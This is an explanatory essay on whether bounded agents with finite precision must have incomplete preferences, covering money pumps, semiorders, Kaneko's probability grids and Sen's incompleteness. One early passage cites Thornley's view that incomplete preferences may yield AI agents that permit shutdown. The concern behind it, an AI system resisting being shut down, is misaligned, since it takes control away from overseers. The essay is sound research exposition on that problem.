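# Finite Precision and Incomplete Preferences: Whether Bounded Agents Are Pressured to Complete Them, and What the Gaps Cost

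## What is the dispute about finite precision and incomplete preferences?

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, assumes that an agent's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or values them exactly equally. Real agents often seem to do neither. Someone torn between two careers may be unable to rank them and still deny that they are equally good. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is a mistake.

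One version of the dispute concerns bounded agents, which have limited memory, computation and time. They cannot weigh their options with unlimited precision, so one might expect all of them to leave some pairs of options unranked. An agent with unranked pairs may miss value that a finer ranking would have caught, but a finer ranking takes more memory and thought, so the dispute is partly about this trade-off. The argument took this form in 2023, in an online exchange between Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and a commenter who held that agents with incomplete preferences inherently miss out on available gains.

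### Preferences, lotteries and gaps

The options can be lotteries, which in this literature are sets of possible results with a probability for each. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) gives the example of leaving an umbrella at home, which might carry a 0.2 chance of staying dry and a 0.8 chance of getting wet. A sure result also counts as a lottery, with a probability of 1. An agent strictly prefers lottery A to lottery B when it would rather have A, and weakly prefers A to B when it either strictly prefers A or is indifferent between them. Bales interprets preference and indifference in terms of how the agent would choose if offered the pair, and takes no position on what goes on inside the agent.

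An agent that strictly prefers neither of two options might be indifferent between them or have a preferential gap. A single choice can't distinguish the two cases, since the agent could pick either option in both. We can tell them apart by slightly improving one option and checking whether the agent then strictly prefers it.

Thornley (2023), in *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, illustrates the test with a Fabergé egg (A) and a long-lost wedding album (B). Suppose someone has no preference between them, and we add a dollar bill to the egg to make A+. If the person had been indifferent between the egg and the album, they would now prefer A+ to the album, because improving one of two equally good options makes it the better one. But they might well still have no preference between A+ and the album, even though they prefer A+ to the egg alone. They would then have a preferential gap, which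 is a lack of preference that survives some small sweetening (an improvement by the agent's own preferences) or some small souring (a worsening, written A-).

The test also works on an agent that cannot report how it feels about eggs and albums. If it will trade the album for the egg and also the egg for the album, it strictly prefers neither. An indifferent agent would then give up the album for the egg plus a dollar. If the agent refuses that trade, its preferences have a gap and are therefore incomplete.

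Some sweetenings are large enough to close a gap. Most people would presumably choose the egg if it came with a million dollars. The width of a gap is the range of sweetenings and sourings over which it persists, measured in money or another common unit. A test with a single dollar shows only that the width is at least a dollar, so the gap might close at two dollars or still be open at ten thousand.

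A gap between two options can't be treated as equality by giving both the same number on some scale of value. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) shows why with an example. Two people, John and David, share one pizza and swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. John ranks pepperoni above mushroom and mushroom above anchovy. David ranks anchovy above pepperoni and pepperoni above mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. If "no preference" meant "same number", pepperoni and mushroom would both have the same number as anchovy, and so would be equal to each other, even though the pair prefers pepperoni. The egg and the album raise the same problem, with the album in place of the anchovy.

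One can extend the preferences until numbers can represent them. A completion is a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and settles the pairs left open. For John and David, any completion keeps pepperoni above mushroom and places anchovy above both, below both, between them or level with one of them. All of these rankings are consistent with John and David's shared preferences, and nothing in those preferences favours one ranking over another.

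### Expected utility and the axiom at issue

The idea behind expected utility is easiest to see with money. A bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility theory replaces the pounds with utilities, numbers for how desirable the agent finds each result, and the objective chances with credences, the agent's degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

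EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where the sum runs over the possible states of the world *s*, Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence in that state, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state.

The theory can describe an agent that doesn't do this arithmetic. Representation theorems show that if an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy certain axioms (Bales lists four), the agent behaves as if it had utilities and credences and always chose the act with the highest expected utility.

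- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: an agent that weakly prefers A to B and B to C also weakly prefers A to C.
- Continuity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C will give up B for a gamble between A and C if A is likely enough, and will keep B if C is likely enough.
- Independence: an agent that prefers A to B still prefers A to B when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third lottery C.

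The dispute is about completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can't be described by an ordinary utility function, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger, while an agent with a gap between two options neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

The usual argument that preferences should be complete appeals to money pumps. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with something worse than it could have had. Defenders of an axiom such as completeness try to show that anyone who violates it is vulnerable to such a series, and so does badly by their own standards.

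Thornley objects that the conclusions of these arguments are not theorems. The representation theorems connect the axioms to expected utility, but showing that an agent will satisfy the axioms requires money-pump arguments, which rest on substantive assumptions about how the agent chooses. He thinks at least one of these assumptions is likely to be false. Bales partly disagrees. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds if the aim is to model how a very capable AI system would behave, though he does not defend this at length. He also finds that no proper money-pump argument supports continuity.

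Thornley and his opponents mostly want to predict whether a sufficiently advanced artificial agent would have gaps in its preferences, rather than judge whether a person with such gaps is irrational, as a philosopher might. The question matters to Thornley because he argues that incomplete preferences look like a promising way to build artificial agents that allow people to shut them down, and the proposal is of little use if such agents reliably fill in their gaps. He grants that agents trained in the standard way might still end up behaving like expected utility maximisers for reasons unrelated to money pumps.

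### The exchange under *Why Not Subagents?*

Wentworth and Lorell argue in their post that gaps in a system's preferences will not last. They say a system with incomplete preferences can commit in advance to a more complete set, or modify itself to have one, and will do better as a result, even by its original preferences. Wentworth had defended the opposite view four years earlier. Thornley replied in the comments that an agent can keep its gaps and still avoid bad series of trades, as long as it looks ahead at the trades on offer. Wentworth answered that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered.

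Thornley worked through a case with uncertainty. An agent holds A and can swap it for B. If it swaps, there is a 50 per cent chance that somebody will later offer it A+ in return for B. The agent prefers A+ to A but has a gap between B and each of them. It can estimate the probability *p* that it would accept the later offer. Swapping now is therefore a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise. If the agent has no preference between that lottery and keeping A, then on Thornley's view keeping A is no mistake, because the agent did not prefer any other available option.

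The commenter thought it was a mistake. An agent that swaps, and takes A+ whenever it can, ends up either with A+, which it prefers to A, or with B, which it does not rank below A. So by the agent's own preferences, swapping never turns out worse and sometimes turns out better. This is a dominance argument, and the two disagreed about whether dominance across preference gaps places any demand on an agent.

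Thornley argued that it need not, and gave the commenter a human example in which A is a career as an accountant, A+ is the same career with one extra dollar of salary, and B is a career as a musician. If *p* is small, one might reasonably lack a preference between A and a lottery that gives A+ with probability 0.5*p* and B otherwise. When *p* is 0.1, the choice is between certainly being an accountant and a lottery with a 95 per cent chance of being a musician and a 5 per cent chance of being an accountant who earns a dollar more. Anyone who cannot rank the two careers will probably not feel that a 5 per cent chance of an extra dollar settles the choice. Thornley concluded that such a person is not instrumentally irrational, meaning that they are not making a mistake in pursuing their own ends.

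The commenter found the example unconvincing, and the reasons given make up the finite-precision argument. It contains three separate claims:

1. Any agent that represents its preferences with finite precision will have preferences that are very slightly incomplete, in the manner of the career example.
2. A version of the agent that could represent the value of its options more precisely would be uniformly better than the agent is, by the agent's own preferences.
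3. The loss is usually small relative to the price of representing and computing finer preferences.

Finite precision means a limit on how finely an agent can represent values or tell them apart. A 5 per cent chance of a dollar is worth five cents in expectation, and nobody can judge the value of a career to within five cents. If that is why the lottery doesn't sway us, the example reflects the coarseness of human judgement and gives us little evidence about whether gaps are harmless. Bales makes a related point in a note on continuity. The nearest thing to a money pump for that axiom assumes that whenever an agent prefers one option to another, it ranks some third option between them, and one might well deny that a finite system has such rich preferences. He treats this doubt as part of a broader worry about whether maximising expected utility is computationally feasible.

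The commenter held that the dominance argument keeps its full force even though simple models only approximate real agents. On this view, humans and other bounded agents cannot have exactly complete preferences, but they may still be able to do better by their own lights. The commenter was also open to studying incomplete preferences, or building agents that have them, if they brought other useful properties, and thought those properties would be well worth the forgone gains in some situations. This position is a little unusual because it treats every gap as a defect but accepts that many are not worth repairing.

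Thornley answered by distinguishing two kinds of agent. Some have incomplete preferences only because they have not bothered to work out the correct completion. For others there may be no correct completion, and he asked whether money-pump arguments put any pressure on these agents to settle on one. He suggested thinking of incomplete preferences as imprecise exchange rates, where nothing fixes exactly how much of one good makes up for the loss of another. The career example fits either description. A person who cannot rank accountant and musician may see a definite difference in value only vaguely, or may see clearly that the two lives have no definite difference in value. In both cases, the extra dollar does not help the person rank them.

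The exchange did not end in agreement. However, the commenter later admitted to sometimes confusing gaps with indifference, and conceded that the possibility of meeting a money pump does not by itself show that an agent should complete its preferences in advance.

The finite-precision argument still stands after that concession, but its claims need to be checked separately. The first question is whether limited precision produces gaps at all. An agent that rounds every value to the nearest hundred dollars will give many options the same number, and it is not obvious whether those are gaps or only ties. The second is whether the claim about precision applies to gaps that have nothing behind them for a finer scale to measure, if there are any. The third is in what sense a more precise agent can be better by a coarser agent's own preferences, since the two differ mainly on pairs that the coarser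 one does not rank. It is also unclear whether the agent, or whoever designs or trains it, would have any reason to make it more precise. Finally, the claim about size seems safe when the sweetening is a single dollar, but the gap between an agent's two careers could be ten thousand dollars wide. In that case we need to know how much the agent forgoes because of the gap, how much it would have to spend to narrow it, and how it could tell beforehand which sum is larger.

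## Does limited precision produce gaps or only ties?

The first claim in the finite-precision argument is that any agent with limited precision has slightly incomplete preferences. To test it, suppose that every option has an exact value in dollars, which we know and the agent doesn't. (Some philosophers would deny that such values always exist, but the assumption makes the agent's limits easy to see.) The agent might round the values off, overlook small differences between them, or know only a range in which each value lies. These three limits lead to different preferences.

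### Rounding values off

An agent might store values in cells $10 wide, recording anything from $500 to just under $510 as 500. Options worth $503, $504 and $508 all get the same entry. The agent prefers the option with the higher entry and will take either one when the entries match.

These preferences are coarse but complete, because for any two entries, either one is higher or they are equal. They are also transitive. The sweetening test confirms that matching entries are ties. Suppose A is worth $503 and B is worth $508, and we add a dollar to A to get A+. The agent still has no preference between A+ and B, but this is a tie because it has no preference between A+ and A either. By its own preferences, the dollar was not an improvement. Any improvement to A that the agent registers must move A into a higher cell, and the agent will then prefer it to B too.

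A computer program that picks the option with the highest score stores its scores with a fixed number of digits, and any two such scores compare as greater, smaller or equal. So finite precision does not imply incomplete preferences, and the first claim is false as the commenter put it.

The rounding agent violates a different axiom, Independence. Suppose it rounds the expected value of a lottery in the same way as the value of a sure thing, and it prefers $520 to $500. It then chooses between a 10 per cent chance of $520 and a 10 per cent chance of $500, with $500 otherwise in both cases. The first lottery is worth 0.1 × 520 + 0.9 × 500 = $502 and the second is worth $500. The agent rounds both to $500 and is indifferent between them, but Independence requires it to prefer the first.

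Continuity can also fail at the edge of a cell. The agent prefers $520 to $510 and $510 to $500, so continuity requires it to prefer some gamble between $520 and $500 to a sure $510. But any chance of getting the $500 makes the gamble worth less than $520, and the agent then records it as 510 or less. Even a gamble with a 99 per cent chance of the $520 is worth only $519.80, which the agent records as 510.

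The agent could avoid both failures by rounding only the prizes and then doing exact arithmetic. It would treat $503 as $500, but would still calculate that a 10 per cent chance of $520 with $500 otherwise is worth 502, which is more than 500. Such an agent satisfies all four axioms because it maximises expected utility, with a utility function that rises in steps. However, it has to hold 502 in memory, although its stored prizes were all multiples of ten. Multiplying values by probabilities makes the numbers longer, and a bounded agent will eventually run out of memory for them.

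### Overlooking small differences

A second kind of agent prefers one option to another only if the first is worth over $5 more. It has no preference between $500 and $504, or between $504 and $508, but it prefers $508 to $500.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce gave the standard account of preferences like these in 1956. His illustration was a long row of cups of coffee, each very slightly sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbours, but most people have a clear preference between the two ends of the row. Luce called the resulting pattern of strict preferences a semiorder. No option in a semiorder beats itself, and two further conditions hold:

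- If *a* beats *b* and *c* beats *d*, then *a* beats *d* or *c* beats *b*.
- If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then any other option *d* either loses to *a* or beats *c*.

One can picture a semiorder as a set of equally long intervals on a line, one for each option. One option beats another when its whole interval lies higher. With a threshold of $5, the $500 option covers 497.5 to 502.5, the $504 option covers 501.5 to 506.5, and the $508 option covers 505.5 to 510.5. Neighbouring intervals overlap, so the only strict ranking is $508 over $500.

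If the intervals can differ in length, the second condition may fail. Suppose the agent judges three familiar options, worth $500, $507 and $514, as finely as before, but can only place an unfamiliar one between $490 and $530. It can rank the familiar options against each other, but not against the unfamiliar one. Economists call this more general pattern an interval order, and Peter Fishburn developed much of its theory.

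The threshold agent passes the sweetening test for a gap. Suppose A is worth $500, B is worth $504, and A+ is a sweetened version of A worth $508. The agent prefers A+ to A, but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. With B fixed, the gap covers values of A from $499 to $509, so it is $10 wide, or twice the threshold.

Some economists would instead call all of this agent's unranked pairs ties and say that indifference is not transitive. The agent's preferences are then complete, but they violate transitivity because the agent weakly prefers $500 to $504 and $504 to $508 without weakly preferring $500 to $508. If we call the unranked pairs gaps, transitivity holds and completeness fails. The agent makes the same choices either way, and its preferences can't satisfy both axioms. We have defined indifference as a lack of preference that any improvement would break, so the unranked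 pairs here count as gaps, except those whose values are exactly equal.

Even so, the threshold agent is a poor model of Thornley's career example. The person in that example is sure that a job with an extra dollar is better than the same job without it, but the threshold agent would not detect the extra dollar even there. Its gaps are also unusually easy to fill by inference. An option worth $506 beats the $500 option but not the $504 one, so anyone who observes both facts, including the agent, can infer that the $504 option is better than the $500 one without measuring anything more finely.

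The same rule appears in work on AI assistants that learn what people want. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, describe a person with a "limit of discernibility", σ. Given two options *y* and *z* with utilities ν(*y*) and ν(*z*), the person picks *z* if ν(*z*) > ν(*y*) + σ, picks *y* if ν(*y*) > ν(*z*) + σ, and may decline to pick if the utilities are within σ of each other. They call the last case incomparability rather than indifference.

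They set this beside a model in which the person has to choose. It adds independent random noise to each utility, so that the person picks *z* with probability

Φ((ν(*z*) − ν(*y*)) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is now the standard deviation of the noise. If we put σ at $5, this person picks $504 over $500 about 71 per cent of the time and $508 over $500 about 87 per cent of the time. The threshold agent would have declined the first choice and got the second right every time. Anyone who recorded only forced choices would see a person with complete preferences who makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues think this is a problem for how developers train language models, because the people who compare pairs of answers usually have to name a winner. It is also a problem for anybody who wants to find out from choices whether limited agents have gaps.

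### Comparing like with like

Another agent knows the values of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album only to within $10, and places each between $500 and $510. A rounding agent would record $500 for both and treat them as tied. But this agent can also compare options by what they have in common. The egg with a dollar bill (A+) is worth a dollar more than the egg alone (A), whatever the egg is worth, so the agent prefers A+ to A. In general, it prefers one option to another only if the first is worth more under every assignment of values within its ranges.

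The album might be worth up to $10 more than the egg or up to $10 less. An extra dollar doesn't settle which is worth more, so the agent has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. This is a true gap, and it closes only when the sweetening or souring reaches about $10.

This agent's preferences are incomplete because it notices the extra dollar. The rounding agent knows just as little about eggs and albums, but it misses the dollar and so has a tie instead of a gap. If an agent acts on small improvements, "no preference" can't mean equality throughout, as the pizza example showed. Someone who admits only ties might say that they know A+ is better than A but are practically indifferent between them because a dollar is so little, but that describes an agent that doesn't act on small improvements.

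The career example has this structure. If the agent can tell only that the musician's job, B, is worth within $10 of the accountant's job, A, then Thornley's lottery with a 5 per cent chance of A+ is worth 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × (B − A) dollars more than A. That amount could be anywhere from −$9.45 to +$9.55, so the agent has no preference. With real careers the range would run to thousands of dollars, and the extra five cents would matter even less.

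Unlike the rounding agent, this agent can keep independence. Suppose it values one option at between $520 and $530 and another at between $500 and $510. The first is worth at least $10 more. If two lotteries each give a 10 per cent chance of one of these options and the same third option otherwise, the third option cancels out and the first lottery is worth at least $1 more. The agent therefore still prefers it, as independence requires. The agent gives up completeness but keeps the other two axioms that the rounding and threshold agents have trouble satisfying, though only if it can do exact arithmetic with its ranges and probabilities.

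Each assignment of values within the ranges acts like a separate utility function, and the agent prefers an option only when all the functions agree. Benavoli and colleagues also discuss agents with several utility functions, and regard their incomparability as the proper kind, unlike incomparability that comes from a threshold. In one of their examples, an option scores 9.47 on one utility and 3.05 on another, while a rival scores 9.10 and 8.88, so neither is better on both. If we add 0.1 to both scores of the first option, it becomes better than it was but still doesn't beat the rival. The agent knows all these scores exactly, so gaps don't require finite precision. Finite precision alone also isn't enough to produce them.

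The two cases are harder to tell apart from an agent's choices. An agent may have several utility functions because it doesn't know the one true value, or because it has several aims. In either case it can follow the same rule and make the same choices.

Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey's *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020) describes a similar agent with a different limitation. The agent has no trouble valuing single results but struggles with options that could turn out in many ways. Valenzuela-Stookey starts from assumptions about which uncertain options the agent can match with a sure one, and proves that there is some number *N* such that the agent understands an option exactly when it has at most *N* different results, ignoring events with zero probability. He motivates the limit with a model of learning from a small sample, in which estimates for options that lump events together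 contain less error.

An agent of this kind judges a complicated option by the simple options just below and above it. Take *N* = 2 and three equally likely states, and suppose an option *f* gives utilities of 0, 50 and 100 in them. The highest-valued two-result option that never exceeds *f* gives 0, 50 and 50, with an expected value of about 33. The lowest-valued one that never falls below *f* gives 50, 50 and 100, with an expected value of about 67. So the agent knows only that *f* is worth between about 33 and 67, and it can't rank *f* against a sure 50. If we add 1 to the utility in every state, the agent sees that the new option is always better than *f* and prefers it, but still can't rank it against the sure 50. This is a gap, and it has the same source as the one between the egg and the album, which is that comparing options directly can be easy even when valuing them is hard.

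Valenzuela-Stookey also considers a cautious agent that values every option at the lower end of its range. This agent values *f* at 33 and the improved version at 34, and prefers the sure 50 to both. Its preferences are complete, although it understands no more than before, but they again violate independence. The agent also values a second option *g*, which pays 100, 50 and 0, at 33. Mixing *f* and *g* half and half within each state gives 50 in every state, which the agent understands perfectly and values at 50. If we replace *f* in that mixture with a sure 33⅓, which the agent values equally, it values the new mixture at only 33.

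### Probabilities with a limited number of digits

So far the agents could use any probability. The economist Mamoru Kaneko has developed a version of expected utility theory that limits the probabilities too. Kaneko (2022), in *A St.Petersburg Market*, applies it to decisions about whether to buy lottery tickets, but the theory is general and shows in detail how limiting the number of digits can produce gaps.

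The agent can use only probabilities with a limited number of decimal places. The grid of depth *k* is the set

Πₖ = {0/10ᵏ, 1/10ᵏ, 2/10ᵏ, …, 10ᵏ/10ᵏ}.

At depth 1 the agent can use probabilities in tenths, and at depth 2 in hundredths. The depth of a probability is the lowest *k* at which it appears, so 25/100 has depth 2, while 20/100 has depth 1 because it equals 2/10. The agent starts with the coarsest grid and moves to finer ones until it reaches its cognitive bound, ρ. Kaneko expects ρ to be small for ordinary people, and points out that even statisticians usually use significance levels of 5 or 1 per cent.

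The agent then compares each sure result with lotteries over two benchmarks, one at least as good as anything on offer and one at least as bad. Each lottery gives the top benchmark with probability λ and the bottom one otherwise. At depth 1, λ can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent prefers lotteries with higher λ. It looks for the lowest λ whose lottery is at least as good as the result and the highest λ whose lottery is no better than the result.

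Suppose the result is *y*. At depth 0 the agent knows only that *y* lies between the two benchmarks, 0 and 1. At depth 1 it places *y* between 0.7 and 0.9. At depth 2 it might find that *y* is exactly as good as an 83/100 chance of the top benchmark, or it might make no further progress and leave *y* between 0.7 and 0.9 however fine the ladder gets. One option is at least as good as another if the bottom of its range is at or above the top of the other's, which is Fishburn's interval comparison again.

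Lotteries over *y* create a further difficulty. Let *d* be a 25/100 chance of *y*, with the bottom benchmark otherwise. Since *y* is worth 83/100,

25/100 × 83/100 = 2075/10000.

Both factors have depth 2, but their product has depth 4. An agent with a bound of 2 can express the chance of *y* and the value of *y*, but not the value of the lottery.

It can put the lottery in a range. The theory has the agent split any lottery into ten equally likely parts that it could handle at the previous depth, and average what it knew about them there. The most informative way to split *d* gives two parts that yield *y* for certain, one part with a 5/10 chance of *y*, and seven parts that yield the bottom benchmark. At depth 1 the agent places *y* between 0.7 and 0.9. It has to value the part with a 5/10 chance of *y* by going back to depth 0, where *y* could be anything from 0 to 1, so that part is worth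 between 0 and 0.5. The range for *d* at depth 2 is therefore

- lower end: (2 × 0.7 + 0 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 0.14
- upper end: (2 × 0.9 + 0.5 + 7 × 0) / 10 = 0.23.

An agent with a bound of 2 can't rank *d* against *c*, a 2/10 chance of the top benchmark, because the value of *c* is exactly 0.20, which falls inside the range for *d*. This is a gap by the sweetening test, since the agent prefers a 21/100 chance of the top benchmark to a 20/100 chance but can't rank either against *d*. On the agent's ladder of hundredths, the gap runs from 0.15 to 0.22, which is hard to call very slight.

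With a bound of 3, the agent can use the exact value of *y* in two of the ten parts and a narrower range in the third. It places *d* between 0.201 and 0.211 and prefers *d* to *c*. With a bound of 4, it finds the exact value of *d*, 0.2075.

Kaneko proves that an agent can measure a lottery exactly if, for every result the lottery might yield, the depth of the result's probability plus the depth at which the agent measured its value is no more than the agent's bound. Among the lotteries it can measure, the agent's preferences are complete and it maximises expected utility. Outside that set, it is not indifferent between any two lotteries, or even, by the theory's definitions, between a lottery and itself. If the agent has measured some result that needed at least one decimal place, a finite bound leaves some lotteries that it cannot measure.

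Raising the bound only adds preferences and never reverses existing ones. If we remove the bound and the agent can measure every result at some finite depth, its preferences become complete and it follows ordinary expected utility theory. But a result that stays between 0.7 and 0.9 at every depth remains unranked against a 0.8 chance of the top benchmark. The agent then still follows a form of expected utility theory, with ranges in place of numbers. So more digits would close some of the gaps that the theory allows, but not all of them.

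A bounded agent of this kind also gives up independence. It prefers *y*, worth 0.83, to an 80/100 chance of the top benchmark. Dividing both chances by four gives *d* and *c*, which it can't rank. Kaneko uses this to explain a variant of the Allais paradox, a well-known conflict between expected utility theory and what people choose. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1979 how 95 people answered two questions:

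| Choice | Options | Share choosing each |
|---|---|---|
| First | 80% chance of 4,000, or 3,000 for certain | 20% and 80% |
| Second | 20% chance of 4,000, or 25% chance of 3,000 | 65% and 35% |

Each chance in the second question is a quarter of the corresponding chance in the first. An expected utility maximiser who takes the certain 3,000 should therefore also take the 25 per cent chance of 3,000, but many people evidently did not.

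In the theory, 4,000 and 0 are the benchmarks and 3,000 is *y*. People who take the certain 3,000 value it at 0.83, and the others value it at 0.77. With a bound of 3 or more, both groups choose as expected utility theory predicts, so the paradox remains. With a bound of 2, both groups place the 25 per cent chance of 3,000 between 0.14 and 0.23, so they can't rank it against the 20 per cent chance of 4,000, which they value at 0.20. Since the experiment forced them to choose, Kaneko adds the assumption that they choose at random, in proportion to how far 0.20 lies from each end of the range. It is 0.06 from the bottom and 0.03 from the top, which gives odds of two to one for the 20 per cent chance of 4,000. If nine people in ten have a bound of 2, about 62 per cent choose it, close to the 65 per cent in the experiment.

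The match is weaker evidence than it looks. Kaneko took the split between the two groups from the data, chose the share of people with each bound, and added the rule for random choice, and he grants that the result depends on these decisions. The experiment also gave people no way to say that they couldn't rank the options, so it can't show whether those who chose against expected utility theory had gaps, had ties, or made mistakes.

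Taken literally, the theory also makes its agent worse at some comparisons than people are, because the agent can compare options only by measuring each against the ladder of benchmarks. With a bound of 2, it places a 26/100 chance of *y* between 0.14 and 0.24 and a 25/100 chance between 0.14 and 0.23. These ranges overlap, so it can't tell which is better. Most people would see the answer at once by comparing the two chances of the same prize directly.

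In the lottery-ticket study, a banker charges $10 for a game that pays 2ᵗ cents if a coin first lands heads on toss *t*, up to a top prize of about $42,000 at the twenty-second toss. The expected prize is 22 cents, so nobody who maximised expected winnings would buy a ticket. Kaneko supposes that people disregard probabilities below some limit but keep the top prize in mind. If a person's cognitive bound is low enough, they can't rank buying a ticket against keeping the $10, and they buy one with some probability. As in the Allais case, predicting what people do requires a rule for choosing between unranked options as well as the gap.

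### Which axiom each design gives up

The designs differ mainly in what the agent does with a comparison it can't make precisely. Here, transitivity and independence apply to weak preference, and unranked pairs count as gaps.

| Design | Complete | Transitive | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds prizes, then calculates exactly | yes | yes | yes |
| Rounds the value of every lottery | yes | yes | no |
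| Values complicated options at the lower end of their range | yes | yes | no |
| Overlooks differences up to a threshold | no | yes | no |
| Keeps ranges and compares like with like | no | yes | yes |
| Uses a probability grid with a finite bound | no | yes | no |

The commenter's first claim is true of only the last three of the six designs. Only the agent that compares like with like has gaps like those in the career example. That design is probably the closest of the six to how people think about careers, so the claim may well hold for humans even though it fails for bounded agents in general.

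Even that agent could have had complete preferences without any extra information. It could value both the egg and the album at $505, the middle of its range, and add any dollars exactly. It would then be indifferent between the egg and the album, and would prefer the egg with a dollar to either. It has enough memory to do this, but it has a gap because it declines to rank options using digits it has no reason to trust. Completing its preferences with those digits would be easy, but the resulting ranking might be wrong about which option is better. The commenter's second claim, that a more precise agent would do better, requires a ranking that is finer and more accurate as well as complete, so there must be something for the extra digits to be accurate about.

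## Is a gap a missing measurement, or is there nothing to measure?

An agent may leave two options unranked because it hasn't finished comparing them and could still find out which is better. Or it may leave them unranked because neither is better and they aren't equally good either. The commenter claimed that a more precise version of any agent with gaps would be uniformly better by the agent's own preferences. That is true when there is a ranking to find, but much harder to defend when the options have no ranking.

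The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen drew an early version of this distinction, between tentative and assertive incompleteness. As Gray defines the terms in the university lecture slides *Optimization and Maximization*, incompleteness is tentative if the decision maker has not yet definitively compared two options, and assertive if they explicitly deny that the options are comparable. These terms describe what a person has concluded, and the person may be wrong. Someone might deny after a minute's thought that two jobs are comparable, when another week would have let them rank the two, or might deliberate for years over a pair that has no correct ranking.

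### When there is a ranking to find

The agent described earlier places the Fabergé egg and the wedding album each between $500 and $510. If it examines them more closely and learns that the egg is worth between $502 and $504 and the album between $507 and $509, it will prefer the album. More precise estimates let the agent get some close calls right without changing any preference it already had. It held those preferences only where every value in the old ranges supported them, and the new ranges lie inside the old ones.

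The gap has also narrowed, from $20 to $4. Before, the agent couldn't rank the egg against the album even if we added or removed up to $10 from the egg's side. Now it can rank them unless we add between $3 and $7 to the egg.

The finer self is less obviously better by the coarse self's preferences, since the coarse self didn't rank the album above the egg. But suppose we offered the coarse self whichever of the two is worth more. This offer is always worth at least as much as the egg, and it is worth more if the album is more valuable. The same goes for the album. An agent that compares the options' values in each possible case should therefore prefer the offer to either item, even though it doesn't know which it would receive. Accurate measurement gives the agent this offer, so the commenter's claim is correct about gaps of this kind, leaving aside the resources that measuring takes.

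Gaps can also come from uncertain beliefs. Hill, in *Incomplete Preferences and Confidence*, proposes that a gap appears exactly when someone isn't sure enough of the beliefs that bear on a choice, given how much is at stake. A person might trust a weather forecast enough to plan a picnic but not enough to plan a sea crossing. More evidence about the weather would presumably close the gap, and the person would then make a better decision.

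### When no ranking is correct

On Thornley's picture of imprecise exchange rates, a gap could exist with nothing left to measure. Suppose someone cares about love and money, and each career has an exact score for both. The accounting job (A) scores 0 for love and 10 for money, the same job with a raise (A+) scores 0 and 11, and the musician's job (B) scores 10 and 0. The person's exchange rate is imprecise, so love has a range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on money. The person prefers one career to another only if its weighted total is higher at both ends of that range.

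| Option | Love weighted 0.4, money 0.6 | Love weighted 0.6, money 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant (A) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Accountant with a raise (A+) | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician (B) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% chance of A+, 90% chance of B | 4.26 | 5.84 |

A+ beats A in both columns, but neither of them beats B in both, and the lottery doesn't beat A. The gap is wide, because with no love in the accounting job, its money score could be anywhere from about 6.7 to 15 without settling the choice between it and B. Measuring the scores to more decimal places wouldn't change the gap, because they are already exact.

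The person could complete these preferences by fixing the weight on love at, say, 0.55. B then scores 5.5 and A scores 4.5, so the person chooses B. But they were already free to choose B. In a single choice, completing their preferences can only lead a person to an option they could already have chosen without going against those preferences, because a completion keeps every strict preference they had. If they had strictly preferred some available option to B, the completed preferences would also rank that option above B, and they would not choose B.

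We also can't rescue the commenter's claim by offering the person whichever career is better. That kind of offer had a definite meaning for the egg and the album, even though the agent didn't know which it would get. Here the two ends of the range are the limits of what the person's concerns settle, not rival guesses about a hidden exchange rate, so "whichever is better" doesn't pick out either career.

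Such a person can still choose sensibly. Sen (1997) argues in *Maximization and the Act of Choice* that the act of choosing matters partly because people often have to decide before they have finished judging, or when they can't finish. Sen therefore separates choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that is not worse than any other. Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks, can't do the first if it can't rank them, but it can do the second by eating either one. Starving is clearly worse than both. In *The importance of incompleteness*, Sen (2018) again argues that theories of choice need to allow for incomplete preferences.

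### Whether the gap narrows

The commenter described preferences like those in the career example as "a tiny bit incomplete". The expected improvement that the person passes up is only five cents, but the gap between the careers can be much wider. Suppose the person would definitely choose accounting if it paid $20,000 a year more, would definitely choose music if accounting paid $10,000 less, and can't decide anywhere in between. Rounding to the nearest dollar, or even the nearest hundred dollars, can't explain a gap that is $30,000 wide.

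The five cents is also a poor measure of what is at stake. If there is a correct ranking, the chance of an extra dollar changes which option is better only when music is worse than accounting by less than about 5.3 cents. Otherwise the more precise self could ignore the dollar and choose on the merits of the careers. But the less precise self might stay in accounting even when music was worth almost $20,000 a year more. If there is no correct ranking, the person loses nothing by choosing either career. The commenter's assurance that the loss is small is much more plausible for the dollar than for the careers.

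A wide gap could still come from ignorance, since someone who has never worked as a musician may be badly wrong about what it is like. We can test this by improving the person's information and seeing whether the gap narrows. The person might try each job for a year, talk to people who have done both, and keep a record of good and bad days. If the gap shrinks to $5,000 and then to $500, most of it was probably a missing measurement. If it shrinks to $12,000 and stays there while the person keeps learning about both careers, there may be no ranking to discover within the remaining gap. Many real gaps are probably a mixture. In Hill's model, a gap could also widen simply because more depends on the decision, so the stakes have to stay the same during the test.

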